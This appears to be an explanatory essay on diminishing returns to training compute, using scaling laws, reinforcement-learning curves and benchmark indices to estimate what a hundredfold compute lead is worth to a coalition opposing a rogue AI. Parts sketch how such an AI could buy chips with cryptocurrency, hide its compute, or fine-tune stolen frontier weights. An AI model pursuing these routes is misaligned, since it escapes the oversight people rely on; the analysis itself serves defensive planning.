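# Diminishing returns to training compute and what a compute advantage is worth against a rogue AI

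## What is training compute, and why would its distribution matter against a rogue AI?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. More of it generally produces a more capable model, so governments use it in regulations and companies compete for the chips that supply it. Five companies own most of those chips. An AI system that escaped human control would probably start with very few, so the people trying to stop it might be able to use far more compute than it could. How much that advantage would help them depends on how much capability each additional operation adds.

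### Training and running a model

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with input text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual continuation, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) separates this stage, called pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever scored well. This second stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave like an assistant.

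Inference, or running the finished model, uses the weights without changing them. The model takes in a question and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

Training and running a model both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, so both can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single multiplication or addition. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token of training text, and running takes about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP to train. The finished model could process about 50 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute.

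The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and the American AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 set a threshold at 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds on the ground that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. It does, but how much a compute advantage is worth against a rogue AI depends largely on how steeply capabilities rise with compute.

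The Nvidia H100, the industry's usual reference chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at a realistic 40% of its peak speed. One H100 would need roughly 800 years to finish a training run of 10^25 operations, while 100,000 working together would need about three days.

### Loss, benchmarks and power laws

The measure of quality closest to the training process is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model given the first three words assigns "chocolate" a probability of 10%, its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.10, which is 2.30. A better model might use an earlier mention of a sweet shop to assign "chocolate" 40%, for an error of 0.92. A probability of 100% would give an error of zero. The loss is the average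 of these errors over a large body of text, and is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

No model can get the loss on real text down to zero, because people who begin a sentence with "I really like" finish it in different ways. This unpredictability sets a minimum loss. Better training can reduce only the loss above that minimum, which is called the reducible loss.

Differences in loss look small. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.156 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens rises by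 about 17%, compared with about 2% at the older rate. But OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and Raschka would have liked to see them against training FLOP. The chart doesn't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, so it can't be used to measure the returns to compute.

Loss also covers only pretraining, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Scores are hard to compare between companies because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Even so, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should adopt loss as a common metric. He regards modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

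A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring them, usually from 0 to 100. It comes closer to measuring what people want from a model. Differences near the top of the scale are easy to underestimate, since a model that scores 98 makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 96. The score also depends on how much compute the tester lets the model use while it works. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising this limit changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A benchmark score therefore describes a model's performance with a particular amount of compute.

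Two quantities follow a power law when multiplying the first by some factor multiplies the second by another fixed factor, regardless of the starting point. In symbols, y = A·x^(−α), where α is the exponent. With an exponent of one half, quadrupling x halves y. Starting from one unit of x, the first halving of y takes 3 more units, the second takes another 12, and the third another 48. More x always reduces y further, but each halving takes four times as many additional units as the one before.

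Reducible loss follows a power law in training compute, with an exponent well below one half. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a widely used 2022 fit that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute.

### The coalition and the rogue AI

A rogue AI is a system that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses the term in this sense, following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and describes one way such a system could get chips. Cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, so an AI that can acquire it can buy practically anything on sale, including computing power.

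A coalition of governments, companies and AI systems acting under legitimate authority opposes the rogue AI. The coalition holds most of the world's AI compute, while the rogue AI holds a small fraction that it has stolen, rented or bought. In the standard example, the coalition has 100 times as much compute as the rogue AI.

A rogue AI outmatched 100 to 1 in compute could still have a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. (Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this unit compares peak speeds, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3.) If the two sides split those 16 million 100 to 1, the rogue AI would have nearly 160,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users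 explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet came to about 103,000 at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. So a rogue AI with one percent of the world's compute would have more than the leading AI company had three years ago. With all its chips in one place and no interference, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two days.

A rogue AI would have a hard time hiding 160,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw as much electricity as well over 100,000 American homes at the power consumption OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. In hiding, it might have to run on a hundredth of that compute, which would make the ratio 10,000 to 1. The figure of 100 is a round number used to keep the arithmetic simple, and there is no particular reason to think it is the likely one. The totals behind it also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*,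 Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so it is easy to imagine a coalition with an overwhelming share. But the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world total. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing what appears in people's Instagram feeds, so the coalition would have to requisition some of its 99% before using it.

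Returns to training compute diminish so steeply that a side with a hundred times the compute may have only modestly better models, so it may not win as easily as one would expect.

### More compute for what?

A chip can do one of three jobs, and "compute advantage" means something different for each.

The coalition could use its chips for a larger training run, putting a hundred times the FLOP into a single model. This would produce a better model, but under the power law each additional FLOP improves it less.

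The defender could instead use its extra chips to run more copies of the same model. With a hundred times the chips, it could run a hundred times as many copies to search for intruders, patch software or watch the power grid. This doesn't make any single copy more capable, except insofar as each one gets longer to work on its problem, which is the effect AISI measured. Whether a hundred adequate copies are worth more than one excellent model depends on what they are defending.

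The remaining use is research experiments, in which developers test new algorithms and data mixtures on smaller models. What they learn lets them get more out of the same compute in all their later training. Researchers combine these gains with training compute in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement from better algorithms and data, so a side that doubles its efficiency benefits, for most purposes, as much as if it had doubled its chips.

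Serving users, running experiments and training final models all draw on one compute budget. According to figures Epoch AI collected, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

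How each side divides its compute can change the ratio between them a good deal. Suppose the coalition has 100 units of compute and puts 50 into running models, 40 into experiments and 10 into its largest training run, while the rogue AI has one unit and puts all of it into training. The coalition then has 100 times as much compute in total but only 10 times as much training compute.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) measures intelligence in units of compute and divides the world's supply among attackers, defenders and everyone else. Barak offers this as a first approximation and admits it is an oversimplification. It is a convenient way to think about the balance of power, but it doesn't account for whether a defender's hundred units went into one very good model or a hundred mediocre ones.

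The main subject here is the larger training run, so an unqualified "100 to 1" means that the coalition's model had a hundred times as much training compute as the rogue AI's. A hundredfold lead in chips produces that ratio if both sides use the same share of their chips for training, for the same length of time.

### Where the rogue AI's model comes from

In the simplest version of the scenario, the rogue AI trained its own model on the little compute it had, or a small group trained the AI and then lost control of it. Either way, the ratio of training compute really is 100 to 1, and the question is how a hundredfold difference affects a model.

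But a rogue AI may never have to train anything from scratch. It could be a copy of a frontier model that someone else trained, whether thieves stole the weights or the model escaped on its own. Weights are a file, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them. On the day of the escape, the rogue AI is exactly as capable as the model it came from, the ratio of training compute is 1 to 1, and the coalition can use its hundredfold lead in chips only to run more copies and more experiments.

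That equality would not last if the coalition kept training. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. At that pace, after about three years the coalition's largest model would have 100 times the training compute of a copy that never improved.

However, a copy can be improved with little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of how regulators might control chips, lists the reuse of existing models among the main ways around any limit on training compute. One method is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Another is fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. In the standard example, the rogue AI has 1% of the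 compute, which is too little to train a rival to the coalition's model but enough to fine-tune a stolen copy of it.

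## How much lower is the loss after a hundredfold increase in compute?

By the most widely used estimate, a model with a hundred times the training compute has about half the reducible loss. Its total loss is only about 5% lower, since most of the loss at this scale comes from the unpredictability of text, which compute can't remove. Both figures come from one formula:

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(−α)

C is training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the loss of the best model a developer can train with it. L0 is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The rest of the loss, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size and depends on the text and the training method. The scaling exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Multiplying compute by r multiplies the reducible loss by r^(−α), whatever the starting point.

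Researchers find the three constants by training many fairly small models and fitting a curve to their losses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that the exponent varies between experimental setups, so the formula describes a limited range and is not a universal law. The fits below rest mostly on runs of under 10^22 FLOP, so applying them at 10^24 or 10^26 is an extrapolation.

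### Why the two best-known exponents differ

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights on text from the web. Loss fell as a power of compute across eight orders of magnitude, with an exponent of about 0.050. Their formula lets the loss approach zero as compute grows. They expected the curve to flatten before then, but saw no sign of it in their data. They advised developers to use extra compute mostly for bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much training text.

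Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = L0 + P/N^a + Q/D^b

The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion as the budget grows. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on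 a wide range of tests. People now call the formula the Chinchilla scaling law.

If the developer splits the budget optimally, the two terms combine into a single power of compute with exponent ab/(a + b). The fitted values were a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, which give an exponent of 0.155.

Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 applies to the whole loss, while Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155 applies only to the part above the floor. At 10^20 FLOP, within the range of Kaplan's 2020 experiments, Hoffmann's formula gives a total loss of about 2.55, a third of which is above the floor. In percentage terms, the total therefore falls a third as fast as the part above the floor, with a local exponent of about 0.05.

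Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found two more causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding weights, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can process. These make up a large share of a very small model, and many of the 2020 models were very small. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted compute Kaplan's way, and fitted a curve with no floor. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from the 0.057 that the 2020 paper gives for its raw runs. (The 0.050 is a correction for ideal batch sizes.)

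Leaving out the floor has a similar effect for the public Pythia models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six of them against their size, and the exponent changes by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the formula has a floor.

### From 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a rounded version of Hoffmann's result:

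L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

Suppose the rogue AI trained its model with 10^24 FLOP and the coalition trained its own with 10^26. The middle two rows of this table give the two models' losses, and the outer rows show the effect of the same ratio at other scales.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.416 | 2.116 | |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.212 |
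| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.104 |
| 10^28 | 0.049 | 1.749 | 0.051 |

The coalition's model has 51% less reducible loss, because 100^(−0.155) is 0.49. Its total loss is 0.104 lower, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is about 11% higher. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, times as much compute, which is close to the estimate of roughly 90 by Fogelson and colleagues.

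With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by only 21%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute (2^20). In Kaplan's formula the whole loss is reducible, so the total would fall by 21%, much more than Hoffmann's 5% despite the smaller exponent. This more optimistic prediction is probably wrong at this scale because the formula omits the floor, the part of the loss that more compute can't remove.

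The table also shows that a fixed compute ratio makes less difference to the loss as both sides grow. A hundredfold lead over a model trained with 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.212, and the same lead over one trained with 10^26 lowers it by about a quarter as much. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets will end up close to the leaders, even if the leaders' budgets grow exponentially faster.

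### What the refits changed

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked Hoffmann's fit using data recovered from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, where the colour of each dot shows a model's loss. The best curve through 240 of these points has a loss floor of 1.82, compared with Hoffmann's 1.69, and an exponent of 0.178. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up.

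On the corrected figures, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. The total loss falls only from about 1.96 to 1.88, because the higher floor leaves less loss to remove, so the percentage reduction is less of a gain for the coalition than it sounds.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, change the formula itself. The researchers, who work at Meta, found that Hoffmann's version goes wrong when a model is very large for the amount of text it has read, or very small. Hoffmann's formula adds the two terms for weights and text as if they were independent, whereas in practice extra weights help more when there is also more text. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, which they estimate from the data:

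L(N, D) = L0 + (P/N^a + Q/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On Meta's 134 runs, the best k was 0.31. The new formula predicted the loss of three larger runs, of about 10^22 FLOP each, with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for Hoffmann's. On a separate public collection of 404 runs, the new formula was much better at extrapolating moderately far beyond the data, but the two were about equally good at the furthest extrapolations.

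The compute exponent is now k·ab/(a + b), or about 0.105 on Meta's runs, where the floor drops from 1.75 to 1.14. On the public collection the floor drops almost to zero, though Videau and colleagues don't think text is perfectly predictable. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data can't distinguish a constant floor from a term that shrinks very slowly.

The next table shows what each fit implies for the standard example. The losses come from different texts and tokenizers, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which use the same runs.

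| Fit | Floor | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss, 100× compute | Fall in total loss, 10^24 to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 21% | 0.34 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.7 | 0.155 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | 56% | 0.08 |
| Videau and colleagues, k = 1 | 1.75 | 0.16 | 53% | 0.11 |
| Videau and colleagues, k = 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.105 | 38% | 0.22 |

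The fits with the smallest exponents predict the largest falls in total loss, because more of the loss is reducible in those fits, so comparing exponents alone ranks them in the wrong order. The fits other than Kaplan's predict that a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.08 to 0.22, which would raise the typical probability of the correct token by 8% to 25%. The upper figure comes from the formula with the better record on large runs, but it requires extrapolating that formula at least a hundredfold beyond any run that tested it.

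### When are returns logarithmic?

People often describe the returns to compute as logarithmic, which means that every tenfold increase brings the same improvement. For loss that is an approximation, and how good it is depends on the exponent and on the ratio. After compute grows by a factor of r, the fraction of reducible loss that remains is

r^(−α) = 1 − α·ln r + (α·ln r)²/2 − …

The first two terms make a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The later terms hardly matter when α·ln r is well below 1. With an exponent of 0.05 and a ratio of 100, α·ln r is 0.23, so the line predicts a fall of 23%. The exact figure is 21%, which is close enough that "logarithmic" is a fair description.

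With an exponent of 0.155, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the part of the loss above its floor by 51%. A logarithmic approximation predicts a fall of 71%, which is the exponent times the natural log of 100. The approximation would reach the floor after an increase of about 630-fold, but the real curve never reaches it. On Hoffmann's formula, three successive tenfold increases starting from 10^24 FLOP lower the loss by 0.061, 0.043 and 0.030. Truly logarithmic returns would be better than this, because each tenfold increase would lower the loss by the same amount.

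A straight line drawn between the curve's two end points fits much better. Its error between 10^24 and 10^26 is never much more than 0.009, so the curve will look straight on a chart that covers a single hundredfold increase. Extending the line beyond that range leads to larger errors.

### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord has asked why anyone found these curves encouraging. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect that from 70 times the resources, and a method that needed such an increase every time would look like a failure.

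Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. With Kaplan's exponent, accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling it takes a million times as much compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of the performance they want, but that power is typically two or three and hardly ever 20. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but doubling that accuracy still takes a million times as much. Paradoxically, AI has improved very fast despite scaling this badly.

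His own answer is that companies had room to spend much more. In 2020 the largest training runs were cheap by the standards of big companies, which could afford to spend thousands of times more. They also had good reason to if the result might eventually do half of the world's paid work, because the investment could then be very profitable even though each extra dollar reduced the loss very little.

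The reciprocal of total loss is also an odd measure of accuracy. On Hoffmann's formula, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.70, compared with 1.90 for the model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and would score only 12% higher on Ord's measure. Any improvement looks small on this scale, so we can't infer from the flat curve that the improvements are worth little.

Gundlach and colleagues make a loss gap more concrete by imagining an ideal observer who reads human text one token at a time, sees the probability each of two models gave to every token, and decides with 95% confidence which model predicts better. The expected number of tokens the observer needs is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. A gap of 0.104 takes about 25 tokens, or a sentence or two. The difference between the coalition's model and the rogue AI's is therefore easy to detect, but we can't infer from this what the better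 model can do with its advantage.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, combines both views. It projected that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share of AI-written programs that work from about 65% to about 75%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. Actual scores had already passed those levels because users had found cleverer ways of applying existing models. CSET also thought that fairly small improvements might lead to valuable or dangerous abilities. If it is right, a fall of 0.1 in loss could matter far more at some points on the curve than at others.

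### Returns to reinforcement learning

The formulas so far describe pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers usually measure RL results by the pass rate, the share of problems the model solves. They need a different curve because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They settled on an S-shape:

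R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C now counts only RL compute. R0 is the pass rate before RL, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, closely predicted the next 50,000.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other supposed improvements only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster, and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. A larger model matched the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the RL compute, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments.

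On an S-curve, a hundredfold advantage can be worth most of the possible gain or very little of it, depending on how much compute the rogue AI has. With B = 1 for simplicity, a rogue AI that uses a tenth of Cmid gets 9% of the possible gain, and a coalition that uses ten times Cmid gets 91%. If the rogue AI instead uses ten times Cmid, it gets 91%, and the coalition, with a hundred times as much compute, gets 99.9%. A rogue AI with a better recipe, and so a higher ceiling, could even outperform the coalition.

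In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimated the returns to RL compute at the leading companies from the few charts they had published. In OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference, which lets the finished model think for longer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The inference line is about twice as steep, so Ord estimated that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, fitted this pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

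Earlier studies had found that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. From this, Ord estimated that it takes a millionfold increase in RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. By the same conversion, a hundredfold lead in RL compute alone is worth about as much as a fivefold lead in pretraining compute.

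Ord argued that companies benefited from RL anyway because they started with so little of it. When RL accounts for 1% of the cost of training a model, using ten times as much adds only about 9% to the total cost. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also make the line steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe improved more than twice as fast as a widely used older one. If the leading companies have doubled the slope since o1, the 10,000-fold figure falls to 100-fold.

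Several studies in 2026 have added evidence from small models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could control all the training data. They pretrained models on human games, then trained them with RL to solve puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved. This amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A check on mathematics with a 1-billion-weight language model showed the same pattern.

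A hundredfold lead in total training compute would therefore give the coalition both a better starting model and more improvement from each further tenfold increase in RL. The coalition would also do better to devote a larger share of its compute to RL. For the smallest model in the main comparison, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly finds that the best model size and training settings for RL follow power laws in compute.

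*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under simplified assumptions, a short stretch of training is approximated well by both an S-curve and a straight line, meaning a fixed gain per tenfold increase in compute. The researchers fitted both to two RL runs on a 14-billion-weight model and often could hardly tell the fits apart. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off as the S-curve had predicted. Because nearly doubling the compute was enough to separate the two formulas, neither is a safe guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase.

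## Is the gap in ability as small as the gap in loss?

The size of the gap in ability depends on how you measure it. A hundredfold lead in training compute lowers total loss by only about 5%, and would hardly change scores on an exam that both models find easy. But on an index that combines dozens of exams, the same lead produces a gap almost as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the better model can probably finish tasks several times as long as the other can.

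### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores follow an S-curve as training compute grows, much like the pass rates in reinforcement learning. The gap in scores between the coalition's model and the rogue AI's would therefore depend on where the two models are on the curve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this into a formula that covers many benchmarks at once. It resembles the method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

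score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(M − B)))

M is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope sharply separates models whose capability is near its difficulty, but barely distinguishes the rest. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a program adjusted every M, B and s together until the predicted scores matched the real ones as closely as possible. Models don't need scores on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap in the benchmarks used to test them. The program used no information about compute or release dates.

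The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a regularly updated version of this scale. Capability has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the highest-scoring model, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They measured the slope by comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in a family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average slope converts to about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, with 7 for Llama 3.1 and 11 for Llama 2. At that rate, the coalition's hundredfold lead is worth about 18 points.

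That figure is rough. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the largest Llama 2 model is 15 points above the smallest, which had a tenth of the compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model is 14 points above a smaller one that had about a fiftieth of the compute. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is therefore 15 points in the first case and 8 in the second, and the small models' scores are uncertain by several points either way. Across the two versions of the index, the scores are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 13 to 30 points for a hundredfold lead.

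These families also date from when developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* warns that pretraining compute has since become a weaker guide to capability, because developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data. So 18 points is an estimate of the gain from a bigger pretraining run when everything else stays the same.

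The next table shows how an 18-point lead affects scores on two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Rogue AI's ECI | Coalition's ECI | WeirdML scores | Gap (points) | ARC-AGI scores | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 138 | 12% and 36% | 24 | 0.5% and 17% | 17 |
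| 145 | 163 | 49% and 80% | 31 | 48% and 98% | 50 |
| 170 | 188 | 88% and 97% | 9 | 99.4% and 99.99% | 0.6 |

The compute ratio is the same in every row, but the gap on ARC-AGI ranges from half the scale to almost nothing. In the last row, a government that tested both models only on ARC-AGI might conclude that the rogue AI had caught up, even though the gap on the index is as large as in the other rows.

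Ho and colleagues chose a formula for the index that makes equal steps correspond to equal changes in the odds of a correct answer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. A constant lead on the index therefore doesn't guarantee a constant lead in usefulness.

Models with the same index score can also differ in particular skills. Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests a model's grasp of images, while Gemini models did better. GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering. So the rogue AI's model could be 18 points behind overall but much closer on the one skill it needs.

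### Nines of reliability

In the table's last row, the rogue AI's model trails by 0.6 percentage points on ARC-AGI but makes about 44 times as many mistakes. Engineers who care about rare failures measure reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. The number of nines is log10(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, so it has no upper limit.

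Fogelson and colleagues derive the price of a nine from the scaling law. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token has to be right. A model with reducible loss L gets each token right with probability of about e^(−L), so it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). When LT is small, the error rate is close to LT. Errors then fall in proportion to reducible loss, and

nines ≈ α·log10(C) + a constant

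With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.31 of a nine, which takes a model from 99% to 99.51%. Adding a whole nine would take about 2.8 million times the compute.

Benchmarks suggest a larger gain from extra compute than this derivation does. On the fitted S-curves, a hundredfold lead cuts the error rate of an already good model by a factor of about 4 on WeirdML and 44 on ARC-AGI, compared with a factor of 2 in the derivation. Neither method is reliable here. The derivation assumes that any wrong token ruins the answer, but a clumsy word seldom does. The S-curves assume a shape near 100% that real scores don't follow, because the benchmarks' answer keys contain mistakes. Still, halving the error rate looks like a cautious estimate of the coalition's gain.

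### Tasks with many steps

Even a halving matters a great deal when a task has many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step correctly with probability p and fails the task if it makes a single mistake. It completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can complete with probability q is therefore

H = ln(q) / ln(p)

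Suppose the rogue AI's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps, and the coalition's model, which has 51% less reducible loss, makes one on 0.49%. With q at 50%, the rogue AI's horizon is 69 steps and the coalition's is 141. The table shows their chances of completing tasks of different lengths.

| Steps in the task | Rogue AI succeeds | Coalition succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 78.2% |
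| 500 | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| 5,000 | almost never | almost never |

The extra compute seems wasted on the 5-step task, but it makes the coalition 13 times as likely to succeed on the 500-step task, though the coalition still fails more than nine times in ten. The coalition's lead in success rate peaks at 26 percentage points, on tasks of about 140 steps. That maximum depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, so if a hundredfold lead in compute at most halves errors, it can't raise the chance of success by more than about 26 points on a task of any length.

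Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful about investment. If a developer cuts errors per step from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, but the length of task the model can complete doubles both times. They argue that tests made of short questions therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing. Longer tasks do make each improvement more valuable, but in the formula each doubling still requires halving errors again, which takes roughly 88 times the compute on Hoffmann's exponent.

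### Do steps fail independently?

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with an exercise in which a model keeps a running total. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up that word's number in a list, and adds the number to the total. It needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to make a plan.

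Most of the models got the first addition right almost every time. But the best model in the main comparison, which had 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the exercise went on.

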